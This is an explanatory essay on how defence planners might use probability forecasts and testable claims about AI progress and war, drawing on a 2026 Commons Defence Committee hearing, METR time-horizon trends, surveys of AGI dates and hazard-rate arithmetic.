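# Probability forecasts and testable limits in defence planning for advanced AI

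## Why defence plans depend on guesses about AI

Defence planners decide which armed forces a state will need years from now and what to buy for them. Warships, combat aircraft and missiles take a long time to design and build, then serve for decades, so planners have to judge which future wars are likely, who will fight them, and what technology each side will have. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the technology much harder to foresee. Some specialists now argue that planners should write down their expectations about AI and war as explicit probabilities that anyone can check later. Others think war is too unpredictable for that, or that there are military tasks AI will never do.

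The Royal Navy's plan to buy up to 12 SSN-AUKUS attack submarines shows the difficulty. These boats have nuclear reactors, conventional weapons and human crews. They will begin to replace the navy's seven Astute submarines in the late 2030s, according to *UK outlines plan to build up to 12 SSN-AUKUS submarines* (Tringham and Scott, 2025). In the Ministry of Defence's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), ministers promised enough industrial capacity to produce a submarine every 18 months. Even at that rate, the navy would receive the twelfth boat about sixteen years after the first, in the 2050s, and would then expect to sail it for decades.

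American planners face the same problem. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) cite the Columbia class of missile submarines. Construction of the first boat began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and the US Navy intends to keep the class at sea until late in the century. The F-35 fighter and the new American intercontinental missile have similarly long lives. Generous, Cook and Pruet argue that planning on this scale has relied on a country developing its weapons at a pace that matches the pace at which its adversaries gain new options from science. They expect AI to make the two paces diverge.

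Generous and colleagues base their argument on a thought experiment about an analyst working in 2010 or 2015. Between 1994 and 2016, entrants in a regular competition to predict the shapes of proteins raised their accuracy on the hardest cases from about 14% to 32%. At that pace, predictions would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years. The weather model FourCastNet runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation, a gain that better computer hardware alone would not have supplied until 2045. Generous and colleagues picked fields in which AI had succeeded spectacularly, and a list of its disappointments would make the difference in pace look smaller. Even so, an analyst who extrapolated carefully from the record in these fields would have been wrong by decades and would have had no sound basis for a better forecast.

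### Where the expectations enter a plan

A British government turns its view of the future into military equipment in stages. A defence review describes the threats and the kind of force that should meet them. An investment plan then allocates money to each of that force's programmes, and procurement officials write requirements and sign contracts. Expectations about AI can enter at any stage, and those that enter early are hard to remove later.

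The 2025 review came from three outside reviewers (a politician, a soldier and a foreign policy expert), who considered the period to 2040 and described the force they wanted by 2035. They declined to fix a design for the armed forces by a set date, because threats and technology would keep changing. Some of their judgements still depend on an implicit forecast of what AI will be able to do. They assumed the next British combat aircraft would be a crewed jet with autonomous aircraft flying alongside it. They also saw no scope for cutting the number of full-time service personnel, even as the forces came to rely much more on autonomy. Both judgements are easier to defend if AI in the 2030s mostly assists people than if it mostly replaces them, though the reviewers had other reasons too, including the number of roles they wanted the forces to fill.

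Ministers promised the matching investment plan for autumn 2025 and published it on 30 June 2026. According to Dods Political Intelligence's explainer *The Defence Investment Plan*, it was the first detailed plan since 2023, and auditors had found a £16.9bn gap between the equipment the ministry wanted and what it could afford. The Ministry of Defence's own *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) set out £298bn of spending over four years. Airforce Technology observed that the government had earlier spoken of providing such clarity over a ten-year period. For 2030 to 2035, the ministry gave broad minimum sums, such as £32bn for new maritime capabilities, and left part of the money unallocated. It explained that it expected to buy technology that nobody had yet invented.

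That reserve is a reasonable way to avoid guessing, but it covers only part of the programme. Shipbuilders are to cut steel for the first SSN-AUKUS boat in 2027. Dreadnought submarines, which will carry the British nuclear deterrent, should enter service from the early 2030s. The ministry will spend £8.6bn in four years on a new combat aircraft with Japan and Italy, and it plans to keep the existing Typhoon fighter flying into the 2040s. Over the same four years it will spend £47bn on submarines, including maintenance and infrastructure, and a little over £5bn on autonomous systems of all kinds. It will spend a further £100m on Project FRONTIER, a programme of AI tools for decision-making, and on other preparations for what it calls "Transformational AI". The Prime Minister's Office's *£15 billion new funding boost to transform Armed Forces* (2026) lists another £100m for a taskforce to get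 AI to the forces quickly. These sums are a poor measure of what ministers believe about AI, because a reactor and a hull cost far more than software.

Some defence plans assume that AI will succeed. The navy's Type 45 destroyers, which defend other ships from air attack, are due to retire from 2035. The Ministry of Defence intends to replace them eventually with uncrewed missile ships and uncrewed radar ships controlled by a new class of vessel. It also wants an autonomous successor to the Wildcat maritime helicopter between 2030 and 2035. If autonomy at sea falls short, the fleet will have a gap in its air defences. The ministry's forecast for combat aircraft was more guarded and would be hard to prove wrong. It wrote that crewed aircraft will stay at the heart of the air force while their primacy comes under fundamental challenge.

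At the procurement stage, planners have to turn the expectation into a specification. A submarine with a crew needs bunks, breathable air, food stores and escape gear, so somebody has to decide whether it will carry one before construction starts. In the review, the Ministry of Defence set out a way to limit the damage from a wrong choice, and it has bought equipment on this model since April 2026. Officials aim to sign contracts for major platforms within two years, for upgrades to them within one year, and for commercial technology within three months. Sensors and software can then change faster than the hull around them. The plan also devotes between 12% and 16% of equipment procurement to novel technology each year, above a target of 10%. None of this lets an engineer remove the crew from a submarine designed to carry one. The Ministry of Defence now labels the plan as the work of a government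 that held office from 2024 to 2026, and later governments may revise the spending, though finished hulls will be harder to change.

### The hearing of February 2026

On 3 February, almost five months before the plan appeared, three witnesses gave the House of Commons Defence Committee very different advice about how much of this guessing a government can do (*One-off Session on the Future of Warfare*, 2026, HC 1682).

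Keith Dear made the boldest claim, telling the MPs that anyone who plans on needing a crewed or partly crewed system in 2030 is making "a fairly large bet against AI progress". Dear is the founder and chief executive of Cassi, a company that sells forecasting, and earlier worked on AI in Downing Street. He said that AI systems were completing ever longer tasks on their own and were also advancing in mathematics, scientific reasoning, robotics and self-driving vehicles. If these trends held, he argued, AI would soon control vehicles of all types. He added that people had bet against AI before, over chess, Go, poker and mathematical olympiads, and had lost. He wanted the MPs to decide what period they were planning for, and the government and the armed forces to say whether they expected the trends to stop or continue.

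Dear's list of lost bets includes only those made by pessimists, but optimists have lost too. Later in the session he gave a possible example, an American law that had required a large share of frontline equipment to be autonomous by 2015. He said the US Air Force hated it and the requirement eventually disappeared. Dear concluded that mandates work because, in his view, the law had driven the development of much of today's equipment. One could as easily conclude that legislators had expected too much too soon.

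A navy may also order crewed equipment for reasons other than doubt about AI progress. If it thinks software will be unable to do the job, its order is a bet against AI. But it may want people aboard because the law or public opinion requires a human decision before a weapon fires, or because a crew can repair a pump when all communication has failed. Edward Stringer, another of the witnesses, mentioned the legal rule that there will always be "a man in the loop", and thought it needed much harder examination. It is not possible to tell from an order for a crewed submarine which of these reasons mattered most. This is a fair argument for Dear's demand that governments state their expectations, but it weakens his claim about what their orders already imply.

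Dear's advice was milder than his rhetoric. Mike Martin, an MP on the Committee who had just visited the Barrow-in-Furness yard where Britain builds its submarines, asked whether it was "a little mad" to spend decades procuring huge crewed boats while AI moved at this speed. Dear suggested putting 10% of the defence budget into novel technologies, so that the forces could switch to them if the big platforms proved obsolete. He did not recommend cancelling the submarines, and he said he was not arguing that the big platforms would become obsolete. The sensible size of such a hedge depends on how likely that is.

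Stringer, a retired air marshal and senior fellow at the think tank Policy Exchange, criticised the planning method. Officials try to define exactly what they need and then find a way of building it over the next ten years, he said, "and that is not going to work". He blamed the delay to the investment plan on a ten-year spending chart in which every large programme depends on the others. He said uncertainty about the future of the Ajax armoured vehicle and the Wedgetail radar aircraft had prevented agreement on anything else. He preferred what he called prototype warfare, in which troops receive a basic working version, find out what is wrong with it, and the results go back to industry.

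Stringer's method is persuasive for drones and software, and Ukraine has worked in something like this way. It also removes much of the need to forecast, since a force that can change its equipment in months has little reason to care what AI will do in 2040. But a nuclear submarine cannot be built as a rough first version. The method reduces the part of the budget that depends on long-range guesses, but that part still includes the most expensive things a country buys.

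Sir Hew Strachan, a historian of war and professor of international relations at St Andrews, distrusted any detailed picture of the future. Before Dear spoke of bets, Strachan had said in an exchange about reform of the ministry that any scenario "will almost certainly be wrong in its particulars", and might be wrong even in its general direction, so that a country prepares for one sort of war and gets another. His example was Richard Haldane, the minister who reorganised the British Army from 1906, whom Stringer had held up as a model. Strachan pointed out that Haldane was trying to save money and prepare to defend the empire, and had no grand plan for the First World War. Strachan thought a government could improve its ability to deliver results quickly, whatever the future held. He also reminded the MPs that old trends continue alongside new ones and that no army starts with a blank slate.

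Strachan was not responding to Dear, and their positions conflict less than they seem to. The more parts a scenario has, the less likely it is that all of them come true. A forecast can concern a single event, such as whether an uncrewed vessel will do a particular job by a particular year, and can be right even if everything around that event is unexpected. When asked how Parliament could legislate for a kind of war that keeps changing, Strachan said that a plan is better than no plan, even though circumstances will force changes to it. His deeper worry, that planners may misjudge the kind of war that is coming, is harder to answer. If they do, even precise odds on the AI in the war they expect may not help them prepare for the one that comes.

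### Putting a guess into words

A probability forecast gives the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a defined event will happen by a stated date. At the hearing, Jesse Norman, an MP, asked the witnesses to score Britain's seriousness about defence from one to ten. Dear answered with a forecast, giving a probability of about 30% that the country would have implemented the 2025 review by 2030, in a way that a reasonable observer would accept. Stringer agreed on three out of ten. Dear's answer can be checked in 2030 because it has an event, a date and a rough rule for judging the result, whereas nothing that happens in 2030 could show Stringer's score to be wrong. Dear later gave a probability of about 20% for a major conventional war but no date, which makes that figure harder to check than his forecast about the review.

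Definitions matter as much as dates. Dear told the Committee that fear of a rival's artificial general intelligence (AGI) was driving much of the competition between states. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds most people at most cognitive tasks. Dear defined it more strictly, as AI that outperforms most or perhaps all humans in all cognitive domains, and complained of a "tyranny of definitions". That same morning, he said, the journal *Nature* had published the claim that AGI already existed. Two people who agree on every fact about today's systems can still disagree about whether AGI has already arrived or is decades away, because they define it differently. A forecast of AGI that omits the definition is therefore of no use in deciding what military equipment to buy.

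A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. The claim that no navy will send an uncrewed submarine on a sixty-day patrol before 2040 is falsifiable, because one such patrol would refute it. The claim that AI will never match a good commander's judgement is not falsifiable until the speaker says what would count as a match. Dear pressed this point when he asked what would change the sceptics' minds. The same question applies to forecasters. If Dear gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, that does not refute him, since events with a 30% chance do happen. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable.

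Submarine builders cannot wait for a long run of outcomes to show whether forecasts are reliable, so planning by probabilities raises three questions. Can people forecast AI and war well enough for a government to act on the numbers? Should the government publish those numbers when its adversaries will read them too? And can people who believe that AI has limits state those limits in a way that events could prove wrong?

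## How forecasts of AI capability are made and scored

People who forecast AI capability follow much the same routine as those who forecast elections or wars. They define an event and write down how a judge will decide whether it has happened. They then collect estimates from several people, combine them into one forecast, and score it after the deadline. The score is meaningful only if the event and the rule for judging it are well defined.

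### Writing the question

The earlier claim that no navy will send an uncrewed submarine on a sixty-day patrol before 2040 would be hard to judge. A judge would need to know how big a vessel must be to count as a submarine, whether an operator ashore may steer it by satellite, and whether a tow home on day 58 disqualifies the patrol. The judge would also need evidence, and navies seldom disclose where their submarines have been. A forecaster can get round the secrecy by asking whether a navy will publicly confirm such a patrol. That question is easier to settle, but a confirmed patrol is less likely than a patrol, so reading its probability as the chance of the patrol itself gives too low a figure.

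In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out to estimate how likely it was that the American government would lead the project that built the first very powerful AI system. Because "very powerful" is too vague to judge, they defined a system called AIR-10, which makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving AI algorithms, and described an experiment to identify it. Some teams would work for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022, and others would work for one week with the new system. Judges who did not know which teams were which would then compare the results. If nobody ran the experiment, a panel of AI experts would decide.

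They defined a government-led project just as strictly. The government had to decide when training started and stopped, and it had to acquire the finished model. A company's training run would not qualify even if the president received daily reports on it and could halt it, because the government would not acquire the model. A law that made companies hand over a copy of certain models after training would not be enough either.

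The final question asked participants to assume that AIR-10 had first appeared in the United States by the end of 2035, and to give the probability that a government-led project had built it. They did not have to forecast whether or when AIR-10 would arrive. If it does not first appear in the United States by then, their answers cannot be scored.

### Collecting and pooling the estimates

Anderson-Samways and Delaney listed 82 possible participants and invited 26, of whom eleven took part: six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. Some of the experts had worked at the Defense Department, the CIA or large AI companies. The group met online for three hours and followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). This protocol lets participants go on disagreeing, unlike the older Delphi method, which pushes a group towards a single agreed number.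 After training in calibration, each participant entered a probability and reasons without seeing anyone else's. The organisers then revealed all the answers under pseudonyms, presented historical data and held a discussion before everyone gave a final estimate.

The organisers calculated base rates from 35 past American innovations by finding what share of each type the government had led. The government led 78% of megaprojects, 63% of ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57% of technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, 40% of general-purpose technologies and 23% of past AI breakthroughs. Advanced AI arguably belongs in all five groups, so the data can support almost any starting estimate between a quarter and three quarters. A statistical tool that weighted the groups equally gave 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%.

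The participants' pooled forecast was well below that, at 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the experts 40%. Some participants thought AI was moving too fast for the government to start a project in time, and others thought Washington would prefer to leave the work to private companies. The organisers pooled the answers by taking their arithmetic mean. Some forecasters prefer to use the median, so that one extreme answer counts for less, or to give more weight to people with better records. In this case, more complex statistical methods produced much the same result.

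Participants also divided the 34% among the forms a project could take. They gave 14% to a government-led consortium of laboratories, 9% to a single private contractor, and a combined 11% to a government laboratory, a nationalised company and legal compulsion. This was a useful check on their reasoning, and for ten of the eleven participants the parts added up to within one percentage point of the whole. They put the chance that the armed forces or the intelligence agencies would control the project at 46% if the government did lead it.

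Each participant also gave a 90% interval, and on average these ran from 11% to 61%. The organisers asked participants to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give the range in which that forecaster's answer would probably fall. On this reading, better information could move the 34% almost anywhere within the average interval.

The eleven participants' estimates changed very little after three hours of data and discussion. The 34% forecast is therefore nearly an average of the opinions they arrived with, and a different group might well have produced another number. Users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, had put the probability of a similar event at 13%, although their question concerned "transformative AI" rather than AIR-10.

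### Scoring, and why one result proves little

For questions that have closed, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability in forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. One who gives 90% to an event that does not happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which is nine times worse. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average score is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

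Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster correctly thinks an event is 70% likely. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound decisive, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is no better than always saying 50%.

One result cannot refute a probability. A forecaster who gives 20% to an event that happens scores a poor 0.64, whether or not 20% was right. Ten such forecasts are still too few to judge her by. If all her probabilities are exactly right, four or more of the ten events will still happen about 12% of the time. With fifty independent forecasts at 20%, twenty or more of the events would happen by luck only about once in a thousand times. If the questions close in 2040, nobody can collect those fifty outcomes before then. Forecasters who want a record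 sooner therefore have to write many questions that close within a year or two.

Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being useful. If a fifth of all weapons programmes finish on time, an analyst who gives each one a 20% chance of doing so will be perfectly calibrated but will not help a minister who wants to know which ones are in trouble. An analyst who can tell which programmes are likely to be late will get a lower, and therefore better, Brier score.

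AI raises two further difficulties. First, the outcomes of questions about it tend to be correlated. If one new training method works better than expected, results in mathematics, coding and company revenue may all exceed forecasts in the same year, so fifty questions amount to far fewer than fifty separate tests. Second, skill at short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues make this second point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in April 2026 by RAND, an American research organisation. Somebody who can reliably judge whether a model will pass a given test next year may still be very bad at judging when AI will match human intelligence, and there are no outcomes yet against which to check forecasts of artificial general intelligence.

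### Extending a trend

People who forecast AI draw mainly on trends, surveys of experts and crowds of forecasters. Keith Dear used a trend when he spoke to the House of Commons Defence Committee. He said that in 2023 AI models could complete tasks that take people about 30 seconds, that in 2025 they could complete tasks that take an hour, and that by 2029 they would complete tasks that take a full working year. He said the time it takes for this task length to double had fallen from seven months to four.

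These figures match the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the researchers ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the time a person needs. A model's task time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its predicted success rate equals a chosen level, usually 50%. The horizon was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and for the best models it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Dear misspoke in telling the MPs that the models worked "to 50% of what a human would do". At its 50% horizon, a model completes the whole task in about half of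 its attempts.

Dear's projection can be checked by counting doublings. A working year is about 2,000 hours, and eleven doublings turn one hour into 2,048. This takes 44 months if each doubling takes four months, and 77 months if each takes seven. Counting from mid-2025, models would reach tasks that take a working year in early 2029 at the faster pace and in late 2031 at the slower one. Dear's date therefore depends on the faster pace, which had held for only about two years when he spoke.

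The trend has held since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Dear's four-month schedule would have put the horizon at about 19 hours by then, so AI is roughly one doubling ahead of that schedule. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes between five and six more doublings. Models would reach 2,000 hours in the summer of 2028 at the current pace, or early in 2030 if the pace fell back to one doubling every seven months.

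The arithmetic is sound, but Dear extended the trend to vehicles, and the figures for an hour and a working year come from tasks done at a computer. A model's success on long software tasks does not show that it can command a vessel, even for a much shorter time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the original tasks as all software engineering or research, and warns that AI's abilities vary greatly from one type of task to another. METR also looked for similar trends in other fields, including self-driving, but the data were often less reliable.

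The gap is widest on tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically. Developers improve models by rewarding them for correct results, which works well for code and mathematics but less well for choices whose merit takes months to appear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's latest tests included some tasks that are hard to check automatically. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of a military commander's work is more like these tasks than like coding.

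A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a weapon. It may be good enough for software that a person will test before using, but a navy would want a submarine to return from more than even 80% of its missions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which are always shorter than the 50% ones.

METR also has more trouble measuring the horizon as it grows. The longest of the original tasks took people 16 hours. The new suite contains much longer ones, but METR has had to estimate how long they would take people. Timing someone on a task that takes a working year would mean employing them for a year. In an earlier check, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and most results fell within the old margins of error. This offers some reassurance, but the check covered much shorter tasks than the ones now in dispute.

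Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores may also overstate what AI can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had released on how they use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at the current pace. If the gap stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmarks by that long, and planners could allow for the delay. More troubling, Naam found that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar shortfall at the research group Epoch AI. Hong tested six models on tasks from the group's own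 work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

The trend could also break. A shortage of computing power or money could slow it, and AI that does AI research could speed it up. Sarma and colleagues point out that extrapolation cannot predict either change, because it assumes the trend will continue.

### Asking experts and crowds

Surveys collect the judgement of people who build the technology, including what they know about obstacles that do not yet show up in a trend. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist by 2047. A year earlier, the median had been 2060. For the full automation of labour, the 2023 median was 2116. Many respondents were probably reacting to the wording, because 69 years is a long gap to explain only by employers keeping people for legal or economic reasons after machines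 can do their jobs. Sarma and colleagues note that changing the framing can move the date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

Older predictions give further cause for doubt. Researchers who examined 95 of them found that experts had done no better than non-experts, and that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction. The sample was small, but AI researchers are not trained forecasters, and nobody has established how to weigh their technical knowledge against a superforecaster's practice.

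Mathematics offers a rare case where a survey forecast can already be compared with events. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve an open problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize attached. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. A panel of experts assembled in 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute was divided over whether this would happen by 2040. A quarter of them put the probability at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. If the solution stands, those forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.49, and Todd's own forecast, which gave only a 7% chance of a solution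 by the end of 2027, will score 0.86.

Crowd forecasts come from platforms such as Metaculus, which combine the estimates of many users, and from markets where people bet money. They respond to news within days, whereas a survey can be out of date before publication. The Metaculus community has been well calibrated on closed questions. Its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

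That date is earlier than the survey's partly because the platform needs criteria that a moderator can check. It therefore replaces a broad idea of intelligence with a short list of achievements, which AI can reach sooner. In betting markets, people who buy a position on 2040 cannot use their money until then, so few take part, and somebody with a stake in an AI company could move the price quite cheaply. Crowds also tend to consist of people interested in technology. Even after months of organised debate in a tournament about existential risk, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed widely about the danger from AI.

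### How past forecasts have done

Todd mainly set out to grade the forecasts of the previous 18 months, including his own. He concluded that nearly everybody had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen months.

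Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He had also misread benchmark scores. When a score is low and growing exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating the first as a gain of two percentage points.

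Some detailed forecasts erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, described AI systems that automate their own development and become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, within three years. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75%. The scenario overestimated progress on a standard test of software repair and growth in OpenAI's market value, and slightly underestimated growth in OpenAI's revenue.

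| Forecast | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| METR's 80% horizon at 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 | Todd |
| OpenAI and Anthropic with $90bn in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 | Todd |
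| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 (a survey of forecasters) | 81% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |

Most of these quantities are test scores, and the largest surprises came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Forecasts about the wider world were more accurate. Todd and most others expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, and there has been none. The difference matters to defence planners because the relevant question about a submarine is closer to a forecast about the wider world than to a forecast of a test score.

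The results are quite different in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades the most prominent public predictions. By August it had graded five of the twelve predictions it was tracking, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four had set dates that were too early. AI had not made radiologists obsolete, written 90% of all code or become smarter than any human by the predicted dates, and AI agents had not joined the workforce in 2025.

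The website's conclusions differ from Todd's mainly because the two selected different forecasts. The website collects bold claims by famous people, which are the claims most likely to be too bold. Todd looked mostly at panels of forecasters who had to give numerical forecasts for benchmarks. Neither sample was random, so neither shows whether AI forecasts are generally too slow or too fast.

Loose wording also lets judges score a forecast generously or harshly. The website judged that the prediction of AI agents joining the workforce had failed. *AI 2027* had made a similar prediction for the same year, that coding systems would come to function more like employees, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it fairly accurate. They were scoring their own work, but the bigger problem is that neither prediction specified how many agents had to do how much work, so two honest judges could disagree about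 whether it came true.

In late 2025 several forecasters moved their dates back. Kokotajlo went from about 2027 to about 2030, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AGI a decade away. A year later, forecasts moved earlier. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published in Defense One on 19 November, reported that experts now thought superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year", because AI was speeding up research and could start a runaway loop. People ought to revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but dates that move by years in both directions within about twelve months are a weak basis for a thirty-year programme. The phrase "as soon as next year" also has no probability attached to it. It could describe an event with a 3% chance, so the forecast would not be proved wrong if superintelligent AI failed to arrive in 2027.

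### Dates for AGI, and how far to trust them

The dates in circulation differ by almost a century, and much of the difference comes from what each forecaster is trying to predict.

| What has to happen | Central date | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates coding | 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) | Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026 |
| AGI, in models based on growth in computing power | About 2030 | Updated models, cited by Sarma and colleagues |
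| AI meets Metaculus's criteria for AGI | About 2033 | Metaculus users in early 2026, cited by Sarma and colleagues |
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | AI researchers in 2023, cited by Sarma and colleagues |
| AI automates all human labour | 2116 | AI researchers in 2023, cited by Sarma and colleagues |

The respondents behind the two survey dates answered in 2023, before most of the progress that upset the other forecasts, and a new survey would probably give earlier dates. Definitions can also shift within a single review. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar. Language models wrote the first drafts of their review, and the researchers say they had to correct wrong citations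 and inconsistent terms, but they may have missed this inconsistency.

In models based on computing power, forecasters estimate how much computation would be enough for human-level intelligence, often by reference to the human brain, and then project when developers will be able to afford it. The best-known model, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, gave a median of about 2050. Later versions with faster growth in computing and better algorithms give about 2030. The approach makes its assumptions explicit, but estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by several orders of magnitude, and a modest change in the assumptions can move the forecast by decades. No independent team has systematically tried to reproduce the main models.

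Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of the evidence that people use to judge how soon AGI might come. Capital investment, growth in computing power and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates get a high rating. The continued improvement of models as developers enlarge them gets a medium rating, and specific dates and forecasts of economic effects get a low one. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent each type of evidence is, not whether it has predicted anything correctly. Even the high ratings deserve some suspicion, because the companies that invest most in AI also make many of the boldest forecasts, so their spending and their predictions are not separate pieces of evidence. Some of them may also be spending out of fear that a competitor will build AGI first.

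The review recommends using forecasts to build scenarios and not relying heavily on particular years. This is sensible for AGI, since no one has a track record of forecasting it, but it applies less strongly to narrower events. Each year, a ministry could ask people who know about both ships and software whether an uncrewed vessel will complete a stated mission within the next eighteen months, without help or a breakdown. After several years it would have a set of scored answers on a subject closer to its decisions than any test of mathematics.

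With narrower questions, forecasters would also have to say which stage of progress they mean. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, usually inside the company that built it, from its use in ordinary products and from its effects on society. American factories did not show large productivity gains until two to four decades after they began adopting electricity. Software spreads much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. A navy also needs to know when it will trust the software with a vessel and its weapons, and none of the forecasts in the table covers that date.

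## How the likelihood of war is estimated

People who forecast war have more evidence to work with than people who forecast AGI, because historians broadly agree on what a war is and have two centuries of wars to count. But the wars a defence ministry most needs to know about, such as one between NATO and Russia, are very rare or have never happened. Estimates of their likelihood come from counts of past wars, statistical models, surveys of experts and the judgement of practised forecasters. Each method produces a different kind of number, but people often quote them all as if they were probabilities.

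### Dear's 20% and the missing period

At the House of Commons Defence Committee hearing in February 2026, Keith Dear said that Britain was still much less likely than not to get into a major conventional war. When Mike Martin asked him for a percentage, Dear put the probability at around 20%, up from around 10% a few years earlier. This was his personal view, not a forecast from the model his company sells. He did not say what would count as a major conventional war, or by when it would have to start.

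The missing period changes the meaning of the figure enormously. Suppose the hazard rate, meaning the chance of war in any year that begins in peace, is always p. The chance of getting through one year without war is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one war in T years is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^T

If Dear meant 20% a year, the chance of war within ten years is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If he meant 20% over ten years, the equivalent annual risk is 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or about 2.2%.

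| If Dear meant 20% within | Risk per year | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 5 years | 4.4% | 36% | 74% |
| 10 years | 2.2% | 20% | 49% |
| 20 years | 1.1% | 11% | 28% |

Dear probably meant a period nearer ten years than one, because he warned the MPs against over-hyping the threat, and a risk of 20% a year would make war more likely than not by the fourth year. This is a guess, though, and the choice of row matters a great deal when buying a ship that will serve for thirty years.

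The formula also treats every year as equally dangerous, which Dear seemed to doubt. He told the Committee that a country which announces it will be ready for war by about 2030 gives its adversaries a reason to act sooner. A risk of 4% a year for five years, followed by 0.4% a year for the next five, also gives a risk of about 20% over the decade. Most of the danger would then have passed long before the first SSN-AUKUS submarine entered service. A forecaster who expects the risk to rise or fall should give a figure for each part of the period.

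### Counting past wars

The best-known record of past wars is the Correlates of War dataset. It defines a war between states as sustained combat between their armed forces that kills at least 1,000 combatants within a year, and it lists 95 such wars from 1816 to 2007, or about one every two years. At that rate, the chance of at least one war between states somewhere in the world over the next ten years is about 99%. The estimate is sound but almost useless to a planner in London, who wants to know about wars that Britain would have to fight.

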